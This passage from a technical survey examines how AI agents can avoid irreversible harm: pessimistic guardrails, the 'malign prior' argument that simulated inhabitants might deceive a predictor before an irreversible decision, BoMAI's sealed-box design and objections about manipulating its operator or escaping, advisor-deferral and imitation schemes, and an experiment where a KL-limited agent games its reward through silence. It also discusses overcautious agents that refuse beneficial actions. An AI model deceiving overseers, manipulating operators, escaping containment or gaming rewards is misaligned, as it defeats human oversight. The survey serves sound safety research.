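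With larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail still often overestimated the risk, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. It usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true explosion risk of one half. Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per step, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

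Later work uses the average over hypotheses instead of the worst plausible one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that considers many explanations of the data and favours the simpler ones, to avoid overconfidence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop its predictor, which learns to approximate Bayesian probabilities and is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from staying silent. For example, if the odds of harm are 1 to 99 with silence and 1 to 2 with an answer, answering multiplies the odds by about fifty.

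They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Their argument measures safety against the Bayesian probabilities rather than the truth, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. In the example of the button with the red lamp, the unfavourable machine gives the new button a 1/4,097 probability of being dangerous after training. A predictor that reports this figure is accurate by the Bayesian standard, but a guardrail with a limit of 1% would then permit the press, which would be fatal. The 2024 guardrail would reject the press if $\alpha$ were 0.0002, because the dangerous hypothesis would still count as plausible.

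### What caution costs

If a button gives reward with probability $p$ and the default reward is $d$, an agent that refuses to press gives up $p - d$ per step by its own estimate. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a default of 1/2, this is 1/6. At $\beta = 0.99$, an agent also refuses when $p$ is 0.98, and so gives up 0.48 per step. Over 50 such buttons, it would give up 49 gains of 0.5 to avoid one loss of 0.5. Refusing is a mistake if the weights are right and reward measures everything that matters, but it may be the better choice if a fatal press stands for a catastrophe that the reward scale doesn't reflect, or if the 98% comes from an arbitrary choice of machine.

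Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which agents that always assumed the worst performed worse than less pessimistic ones. They argue informally that a moderately pessimistic agent could still outperform people, because a 99% pessimistic agent can use any pattern of which it is more than 99% sure, and people probably overlook many such patterns. Their theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually matches its advisor, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. An agent that never presses a good button still satisfies the guarantee if its advisor never presses that button either.

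A cautious agent may remain too cautious no matter how much data it gets, because some simple hypotheses can fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that an advisor could demonstrate which actions are safe.

Imitation has the same drawback. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds how far such an imitator can diverge from the demonstrator, provided that $\alpha$ is below the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using this imitator to restrain an agent that maximizes reward, and sums up the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". But if the demonstrator always turns left under one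 plausible model and always turns right under another, the imitator gives both actions a probability of zero. The agent then has to ask for help, and may need to keep asking for as long as it runs.

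## Hypotheses that predict well and then mislead

"Red means danger except at this button" is a longer program than "red means danger", and on most machines the extra bits lower its weight. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described hypotheses that can make such an exception without the extra bits. Their programs describe universes with intelligent inhabitants, who choose when to output a correct prediction and when to output a false one. Mark Xu reviewed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), where "malign" means that such inhabitants could steer the decisions of anyone who relies on the prior.

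### Universes with inhabitants

The shortest program for a task may work indirectly. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must be written ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the new language is to write that one command with its letters repeated and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

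Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. This second program may be shorter, because the early universe is probably simpler to describe than a room on Earth, and the prior doesn't penalize it for taking longer to run. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types. If that universe has very simple laws, this program could be the shortest of the three.

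The first premise is that short programs can specify such universes. The Game of Life produces rich patterns from very simple rules, and Xu expects evolution to occur in many universes because it is a simple regularity. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading symbols off the simulated universe, such as recording the state of one cell at regular intervals.

The second premise is that the inhabitants can find out which data matter. If they discover that their universe has simple laws, they can infer that it has a noticeable weight in other people's priors. They can then look for output channels with short descriptions and take control of them. We could do the same in principle. For example, some program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control its output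 by moving iron, though the program is too complicated to have much weight.

The inhabitants also have to choose whose data to predict. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they might do this. They would sample many civilizations and identify the data to which those civilizations apply Solomonoff's method. They would then favour the cases in which their own universe has a high prior weight and a false prediction would gain them the most. For example, if a civilization used the prior to decide which program to run next, the inhabitants could get it to run one that serves their goals.

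### Counting the bits

The third premise is that the total weight of these hypotheses rivals that of the honest one, which describes our universe and where our data are in it. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy calls the second part a bridge rule, because it connects the laws of physics to the agent's observations. The two lengths are roughly

$$K_{\text{honest}} \approx K(\text{our universe}) + K(\text{bridge rule})$$

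$$K_{\text{inhabitants}} \approx K(\text{their universe}) + K(\text{output channel}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

where $s$ is the share of their output that the inhabitants devote to our data. If they divide it equally among 1,024 targets, they lose ten bits on each.

Xu estimates the inhabitants' side with the Game of Life:

| Part of the program | Bytes | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the game | 6 | 48 |
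| Starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square | 8 | 64 |
| Output channel | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 128 |

The rules take 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language and 32, 39 or 96 in others. Xu uses the lowest figure because the inhabitants can concentrate on people whose reference machine suits them. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest. A pattern of ten cells can grow forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8 × 8 square leads to intelligent life. Xu's overall range is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

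The inhabitants gain a further advantage by concentrating on a few targets. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest saves the inhabitants 20 to 30 bits for the machine and 10 for the decision.

For the other side, Xu estimates that the data available at an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so even 1,000 bytes for a universe seems little. I don't think this comparison settles anything, because the honest hypothesis has to account for the same megabyte. The inhabitants' influence depends on the difference between the total lengths of the two hypotheses. Suppose, for illustration, that our universe takes 1,000 bits and the bridge rule 400. If the inhabitants' universe takes 128 bits, they could divide their output among $2^{1272}$ targets and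 still match the honest hypothesis. If it takes 8,000 bits, they would be 6,600 bits behind before dividing their output at all, and would have practically no influence.

If the inhabitants' universe is about as complex as ours, the first terms cancel. The honest hypothesis then has to describe one particular keyboard or camera, while the inhabitants can use whichever channel is easiest to describe. A sceptic can answer that a program without inhabitants could also search directly for "data that someone is using this prior to predict for an important decision". If that instruction is short, honest predictions get the same advantage. Defenders doubt that anyone can define "important" in so few bits, whereas the inhabitants can work out what it means without making the program longer. Nobody has done this count properly. One reviewer of Xu's post asked for at least an attempt at numbers, because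 it is easy to miscount universes in a verbal argument.

### Objections to the premises

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers five objections:

| Objection | Premise it attacks | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simplest channels start at step 0, before anyone has evolved | The inhabitants can control a cheap channel | The honest program also has to start reading late, and some large numbers have short descriptions |
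| Some channels are too fast to control | The inhabitants can control a cheap channel | They can calculate first and broadcast later, or use the simplest channel they can control |
| Simulating other universes takes computing power that the inhabitants want for themselves | They have a reason to try | The cost is roughly fixed, and it may buy influence over many universes |
| A program that predicts well and then deceives is longer than one that only predicts well | Their weight rivals the honest hypothesis's | The deception isn't in the program, because the inhabitants decide on it |
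| Civilizations with opposite goals cancel each other out | Their influence has a net effect | The simplest universe may dominate, or 100 equal civilizations may each act with a 1% chance |

The reply to the fourth objection is what separates these hypotheses from "red means danger except at this button".

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 discussion, the critic objects that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. The reply is that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of many problems, but the inhabitants have to anticipate a predictor that no program can compute, and I haven't seen an argument that a shortcut exists for that.

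Another reviewer of Xu's post argued from Solomonoff's theorem that inhabitants who keep deceiving lose their influence, because with enough data the prior predicts as well as any computable hypothesis. The reviewer added that this guarantee fails when the data depend on the predictor's own output, as AIXI's do. Someone replied that the inhabitants could save their false predictions for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. The same person thought the problem unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, since it arises only if a predictor is far weaker than the agents its hypotheses describe, a situation to avoid anyway.

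Xu also suggests that the problem may not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy disagrees, and tells a story in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not, say, a milkmaid. The best explanation it finds is that someone in a simpler universe is simulating the world from the being's point of view, so it tries to please the simulators instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks this could happen to any Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and can reason well enough about other possible universes.

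### One false prediction before an irreversible act

Dominance limits how often the inhabitants can deceive. If the honest hypothesis is deterministic and has $K$ bits, the inhabitants use up ten of those bits each time they push the probability of the truth down to 1/1,024. With $K = 1{,}400$, they can do this at most 140 times in an infinite sequence. That limit is good enough for a predictor, but it may not protect an agent facing a trap, because a single error could destroy the agent.

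Suppose the one-time button ends all reward, as the honest hypothesis predicts. The inhabitants have predicted everything correctly so far, and they now predict that pressing the button will bring a reward of 1 forever. If their hypothesis leads by ten bits, the agent presses the button. If the act were reversible, the agent would lose one step's default reward of 1/2 and never trust that hypothesis again.

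Training can't remove this hypothesis, or any other that predicts correctly throughout training. A false prediction ends the inhabitants' influence, so they have reason to save it for a decision that nobody can reverse. Considering every plausible hypothesis helps only if the true one still counts as plausible. In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one participant noted that a plausibility threshold stops working once misleading hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, which happens when the true one is about 30 bits behind.

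### Penalizing memory

Changing the prior might further reduce the relative weight of such hypotheses. Xu considers the speed prior, which also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs for $2^{40}$ steps loses 40 bits. The inhabitants have to evolve, discover their physics and simulate other universes, all of which takes time. But the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that even a fast program may be malign. It might search for a method of prediction and then run it. Finding an efficient method could take longer than running a wasteful one, and the wasteful method's extra running time could be used for deception. Xu also suggests using some precise historical data to choose the reference machine, so that the inhabitants can't easily tell which machine to target.

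Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalize hypotheses that use more memory. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, so anything it causes outside the room happens too late to increase that reward.

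One hypothesis might be that the reward is the number the operator gives, and another that it is the number finally stored in the computer's memory. The two predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting some outside process that later changes the stored number.

To favour the first kind of hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues give each hypothesis two working memories. One is unlimited but unavailable during an episode. The other has $\ell$ cells and is always available. A hypothesis has to output its observations and rewards during the episode, and its weight includes the factor

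$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

A hypothesis that models only the room during the episode can use the unlimited memory to compute what happened elsewhere once the door opens. A hypothesis whose rewards depend on how the agent's actions affect the outside world must compute those effects before it can output the rewards, so it should need more cells.

Suppose the model of the room needs 1,000 cells, and a rival that also tracks the outside world needs 1,040 but has a program 60 bits shorter. With $\beta = 1/2$, each cell adds one bit to the penalty, and the rival is 20 bits ahead. With $\beta = 1/4$, each cell adds two bits, and the rival is 20 bits behind. But a severe penalty slows learning. At $\beta = 1/4$, a crude model with 100 cells starts 1,800 bits ahead of the accurate room model on memory alone. Enough data can overcome this lead because the penalty applies once, not in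 every episode.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more cells than the true one. They call a hypothesis benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside effects of the agent's actions in that episode. A hypothesis is sufficiently accurate if its probabilities for the entire future, given how the agent will act, are within some small $\varepsilon$ of the true ones.

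They also assume that the true environment has some weight and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the highest weight, and that hypothesis eventually becomes accurate. Hypotheses that need more cells than the true one could still repeatedly have the highest weight. But if their combined prior weight is, say, a hundredth of the true one's, the chance that this continues forever is at most about 1%. A smaller $\beta$ lowers their combined weight relative to the true hypothesis's, so the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign hypotheses goes to 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero.

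A human advisor takes over for some episodes. A separate theorem shows that these episodes become rarer and that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the advisor.

To support the assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs on a public leaderboard for learning tasks. Among the programs with above-median performance, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence for a claim about every accurate hypothesis.

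The theorem sets no bound on when the agent becomes safe. A hypothesis whose inhabitants will deceive the agent later isn't accurate in the required sense, so the assumption doesn't cover it. The inhabitants could also do most of their planning between episodes, when memory is unlimited. If their plan for the next episode fits into as few cells as the model of the room, the penalty doesn't disadvantage them. Under the theorem, they could therefore deceive the agent any finite number of times. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

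### Objections from the discussion

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of the paper, began with the first version, which penalized computing time instead of memory. Wei Dai objected that the leading hypothesis might then simulate an alien superintelligence that had found a fast way to predict the operator and would eventually use its position to take over. Cohen answered that running the aliens' method directly would be faster than simulating aliens who run it. Dai replied that the program simulating the aliens might still be shorter, since the aliens would invent the method themselves.

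Christiano showed that the time penalty was easy to avoid. Suppose simulating the true physics takes $10^{15}$ steps per episode. A program could calculate its predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a table. The first version didn't penalize this preparation, so the program would need only the few extra bits that specify $N$. Cohen responded by changing the prior, and later replaced it with the memory penalty.

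Christiano also pointed out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a hypothesis loses weight whenever it makes a false prediction about what the agent actually does, so it can mislead the agent only finitely often, with or without a special prior. This applies to the published version too. Cohen replied that he wanted harmful hypotheses to lose their influence without the agent having to test them by doing something dangerous. That would be an advantage where one test can be fatal, but the theorem gives no protection before some unknown episode.

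David Krueger questioned whether ignoring the outside world saves anything. To predict the operator, a hypothesis may have to model what he expects to happen after he leaves, and it could then use that model to predict what does happen. Cohen doubted that the operator would think of everything relevant. Krueger's objection also weakens the case for the memory penalty, because a good model of the room may already include part of the world outside.

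Other objections in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concern the operator. Dai pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator's mind if this raised its reward, and feared that the operator might then spread harmful but persuasive ideas outside the room. Cohen thought a catastrophe unlikely because the agent gains nothing from what happens after the episode. Dai also noted that if the operator asked whether symptoms required emergency treatment, the agent would say no even when they did, because the operator would leave the room if it said yes. Christiano similarly expected the agent to give answers that look good to people instead of good answers.

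The arrangement also depends on the room being secure. Cohen's sketch puts a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum around each inner box and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum destroys the computer. One participant wouldn't trust such a box to hold a superintelligent AI, and argued that the harder it is to manipulate the operator, the more the agent gains by finding another way out. Cohen agreed that the agent would be unsafe if the box weren't secure.

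### A prior without simulation hypotheses

A more direct remedy is to remove the misleading hypotheses from the prior. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, the study of which simple laws produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds want and what resources they have, and therefore how likely various simulations are. In principle, designers could use the answers to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult in practice. She also warns that the knowledge could be dangerous, and that people would have to commit in advance to resisting blackmail by potential simulators.

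It can be hard to recognize which programs to exclude. A program for a universe may contain only its laws and starting state, with nothing to indicate that someone will evolve there and take over the output channel. Excluding a program could also be a mistake. In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy imagines that a physical constant has exactly the value that simulators would prefer, with no other explanation. It would then be rational to take the simulators seriously, but an agent with an atheist prior never could.

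Kosoy's own approach is to give up Cartesian agents. In her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the universe itself and need no bridge rule, so the inhabitants no longer gain by having a shorter one. Another participant in the discussion of Xu's post agreed that this removes one advantage but thought the inhabitants would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. By Xu's rough guesses, that benefit is 30 to 40 bits, which could be enough on its own to exceed a threshold that allows a gap of only 30 bits.

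## Relying on an advisor who knows the dangers

An agent's false prediction about a fatal button does no harm if the agent doesn't press the button until someone who knows what it does has pressed it. An advisor is a person or policy with such knowledge, whom the agent can consult or allow to act. The advisor's choices give the agent evidence that an act is safe before the agent has tried it, which a blank prior lacks. The advisor doesn't have to put this knowledge into words. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes this as especially attractive because human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalize.

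### Ten doors

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with ten doors that look identical. Eight give a reward of 0.5, one gives 1, and one ends all future reward. After opening a safe door, the agent returns to the corridor. It knows all this, but not which door is which. Whenever it asks, an advisor opens one of the nine safe doors at random, and the agent gets the reward. The table compares four rules over 1,000 steps.

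| Rule | Chance of opening the fatal door | Expected total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a random door at every step | Almost 1 | 5 |
| Try new doors until one gives 1, then keep using it | 1/2 | 500 |
| Ask the advisor at every step | 0 | 556 |
| Ask until the advisor opens the door that gives 1, then keep using it | 0 | 996 |

Under the second rule, the agent is equally likely to reach the fatal door or the best door first. Under the last rule, it asks nine times on average. The first eight of these steps each give a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, so the agent loses only 4 units of reward. Asking forever is just as safe but gives up nearly half the reward, so a useful method needs a rule for when to stop asking.

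### Delegating until every hypothesis permits the act

Kosoy's agent works in a world with finitely many situations and actions. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, so the advisor's choices are evidence about the environment. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every situation it takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$.

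The agent uses Thompson sampling, acting on one hypothesis for a set number of steps before drawing another. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold $\eta$. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the true hypothesis is among those remaining and the real advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

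In the corridor, there are 90 ways to place the best door and the fatal one. Suppose the agent draws a hypothesis in which door 3 is best. Under nine other hypotheses, door 3 is fatal and the advisor would never open it, so the agent delegates. The advisor opens door 5 and gets 0.5. This rules out the nine hypotheses in which door 5 is fatal and the nine in which it is best. In the remaining 72, the best door is one the advisor hasn't opened, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor opens the door that gives 1. This is the last rule in the table.

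Kosoy measures regret from the start, so an agent that enters a trap is charged for everything it loses there. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the average discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\,\Bigl(N^6 \ln N\,\bigl(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\bigr)(\tau + 1)\Bigr)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\tau$ reflects how much the agent can lose from a non-fatal error, and $C$ is a fixed constant. If the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the last factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

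However, the first factor is large, at least 2,600 with 90 hypotheses, ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Even if $C$ is 1, the bound is uninformative in the corridor until the horizon exceeds about $5 \times 10^{13}$ steps, although the agent loses only about 4. The bound also doesn't cover a Solomonoff prior, which has infinitely many hypotheses. Safety isn't certain either, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. The chance of this is at most about $\eta N$, so a designer has to choose a small $\eta$, which allows more delegations.

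### Deferring when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated. They then proposed Mentee, an agent intended for all computable environments that never explores by itself. It either maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the advisor choose the action. They assume that the advisor's policy is in a countable class known to the agent, but the advisor doesn't need to be near optimal.

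Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. Let $G_{m,k}$ be the information it expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the advisor's control. The probability that it defers is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Bigl\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Bigr\}$$

where $\eta$ now sets the agent's eagerness to explore. There are $m$ terms for each length $m$, so the fractions in front add up to $\sum 1/(m(m+1)) = 1$, and the total can't exceed 1. Earlier values of the expected gain count too, which keeps the probability up long enough for the advisor to complete an informative sequence of actions.

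Because the prior has finite entropy, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information on average, so its probability of deferring to the advisor goes to zero. By then Mentee correctly predicts the results of the advisor's policy and would notice if its own policy did worse, so in the long run its value is at least the advisor's. The proof requires a limited planning horizon, which the usual discounting provides.

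This second guarantee compares the two policies from wherever Mentee has ended up, so it holds even if Mentee is in a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself while maximizing reward. In the corridor, Mentee doesn't treat a door as more dangerous because the advisor avoids it, since it keeps separate beliefs about the environment and the advisor. If the ordinary doors gave 0.4 instead of 0.5, searching the untried doors would be worth about 0.5 per step to an agent that looks far ahead. Mentee would then start searching at any step when it wasn't deferring to the advisor, with an even chance of reaching the fatal door first.

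The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and dispensers. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the advisor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including a Thompson sampler. It deferred to the advisor on about 7% of steps.

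An agent that explores into traps was almost bound to lose this comparison, because the penalty was −30 forever. Mentee's advantage over its advisor is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn to avoid traps from someone who is poor at collecting reward. But the advisor knew the dangers perfectly, and the grid was small.

### Copying the advisor

An agent can avoid Mentee's risk by imitating the advisor instead of maximizing reward. The pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the advisor gives it, and asks the advisor with the remaining probability. Suppose it has two plausible models. In one, the advisor is equally likely to open any of doors 1 to 9, and in the other, any of doors 2 to 10. The imitator then opens each of doors 2 to 9 with probability 1/9, never opens door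 1 or 10, and asks with the remaining probability of 1/9. If the advisor opens door 1, that rules out the second model.

The advisor's true policy has to be in the imitator's class. If $w$ is its prior weight and $\alpha$ is the plausibility threshold, the query probabilities $q_t$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t q_t^3\Bigr] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Bigr)$$

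The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. In a toy example, it took over from a travel agent who chose four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of her, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching the client's taste. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. If the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to give much idea of how many queries to expect in practice.

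Another theorem limits how much likelier the imitator can make a bad event. Suppose the event has probability $p$ over $t$ steps when the advisor acts throughout. The probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays plausible is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,\bigl(\ln X - \ln\ln(1+X)\bigr)^3}, \qquad X = \Bigl(\frac{t^2 s}{27\,p}\Bigr)^{1/3}$$

The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but only about as fast as the inverse cube of $\ln(1/p)$. With two actions, $w = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only if $p$ is below roughly $10^{-730{,}000}$, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for events that are merely rare.

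The guarantee is much stronger for actions the advisor would never take. If the true model gives an action zero probability and remains plausible, the imitator also gives it zero probability. The true model always remains plausible with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, which is 90% with these numbers. The bound on bad events, unlike this guarantee, also assumes that the environment and the advisor respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions.

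*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends imitation to a Solomonoff mixture over complete histories of actions and observations. Joint AIXI also has such a mixture, but Ortega's agent never counts its own actions as evidence. It draws a hypothesis according to the updated weights and takes the next action that hypothesis specifies. Ortega proves that the agent's total divergence from any computable target behaviour is finite, so it makes only finitely many large errors. This is a strong result for learning a skill, but it does not rule out a fatal error.

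### When no situation comes up twice

In a finite world, an agent can eventually ask about every situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider infinitely many situations, since an agent in the real world will probably never meet exactly the same one twice. They represent each situation as a point in $n$ dimensions and assume local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the advisor did at a nearby point, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the action the advisor would take at the current point by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two points.

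If doors come in every shade of grey and an advisor has opened one of a certain shade, the assumption implies that a slightly darker door is probably safe too. This excludes a world in which danger begins abruptly at some shade, unless the agent represents safe and dangerous doors as far apart. It also excludes many cases like "red means danger except at this button", which an agent with a Solomonoff prior has to consider.

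The agent predicts what the advisor would do. If the advisor has taken that action at a point within distance $r$ of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the advisor and does what the advisor does. It also asks at random moments to improve its predictions. If the agent makes a mistake on its own, the same action was right at a point within distance $r$, so the mistake does at most $Lr$ damage. If $r$ shrinks as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, the total damage goes to zero.

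Plaut and colleagues then show that this is enough to secure high reward. The agent never sees the damage, so the limit holds for every possible way of measuring it. One such measure counts any shift in the chance of entering a particular set of situations as damage. The agent must therefore be about as likely as the advisor to end up in any such set, so its rewards can't be much lower than the advisor's. They compare the agent and the advisor from the same starting point, with each following its own path. If the advisor reaches a heaven and the agent a hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, whereas Mentee's guarantee would not count the loss.

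Both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps spent asking after $10^8$ steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 43% | $10^{44}$ |

Each added dimension multiplies the number of small regions the advisor has to cover. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it needs fewer queries. They also say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a known and sufficiently simple class of possible advisor policies, and a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from the old ones. Recognizing unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem, and an agent that mistakes a new danger for something familiar won't ask the advisor for help.

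### Advisors who err, and agents that could do better

Suppose the advisor in the original corridor picks at random from all ten doors on 1% of its turns, so each query has a 0.1% chance of being fatal. An agent that asks at every step for 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of dying. An agent that stops asking once it has seen the best door has a 0.9% chance. Asking less often is safer here because the agent sees at once whether a door was safe. If the harm took 100 steps to appear, the agent could copy the mistake many times before finding out.

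The formal guarantees differ in how they handle an advisor's errors. Kosoy's check depends on the advisor having exactly zero probability of taking a dangerous action. If every hypothesis gave the advisor a one-in-a-million chance of opening any given door by mistake, every door would pass the check and the agent would never ask for advice. Plaut and colleagues allow a flawed advisor, but they measure regret against that advisor. If the advisor's policy leads to a trap half the time, an agent that does the same has no regret.

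The advisor could instead let the agent choose its actions and veto the dangerous ones, which would interfere less with a capable agent. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the advisor can recognize the danger. But they point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed them. An advisor who chooses the actions can avoid such sequences without having to understand the agent's plan well enough to veto it.

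But if the agent takes only actions the advisor might take, its reward is limited too. In the corridor, a perfect imitator keeps opening all nine safe doors at random and earns 556. Kosoy's agent earns 996, because it remembers which of the advisor's doors was best. It can combine the advisor's best choices from different situations into a policy better than the advisor's own, as long as the advisor sometimes makes each of those choices.

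If the advisor never opens the best door, no method can find it safely. Once the agent has seen all eight ordinary doors, two remain, and its observations would be the same if the best door and the fatal door were swapped. Opening either one has a 1/2 chance of ending all reward. So an agent can go beyond what its advisor has shown only if it has other evidence or accepts the risk.

### Staying close to an imitator

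A common compromise lets an agent maximize reward but penalizes it for departing from an imitator of trusted people. Developers do this when they train language models for reward, with the original predictive model as the imitator. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much evidence, on average and in bits, the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent rather than the imitator chose them.

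*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* identifies a gap in this reasoning. Suppose trusted people never open the fatal door, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1/1,000 because its data don't rule this out. An agent certain to open the door is only about 10 bits from the imitator, although infinitely far from the people. The imitator alone would rarely cause harm, but an agent that expects reward from opening the door can use all of its allowed distance from the imitator to do so.

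The gap is widest in new situations. For every model of the trusted people, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the agent's utility. If specifying this change takes 50 extra bits, the second model has at least $2^{-50}$ of the first one's weight, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. After the event, the imitator gives the maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-50}$, so the agent can adopt it for the rest of its lifetime for a one-time penalty of about 50 bits. More training helps only because simple events occur during it and are then no longer unprecedented. The description length of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

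An experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model that was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher and got reward when a student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote, had a positive tone. Its limit was 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned a reward of 0.5. It used most of its allowance early on to switch to silence, and could then stay mostly silent while using little more. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

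An allowance of 10 nats covers behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The paper considers it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a teacher. So the experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small allowance can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the claim about reward-maximizing behaviour in general, and the paper concedes that current systems are too weak to show the full effect.

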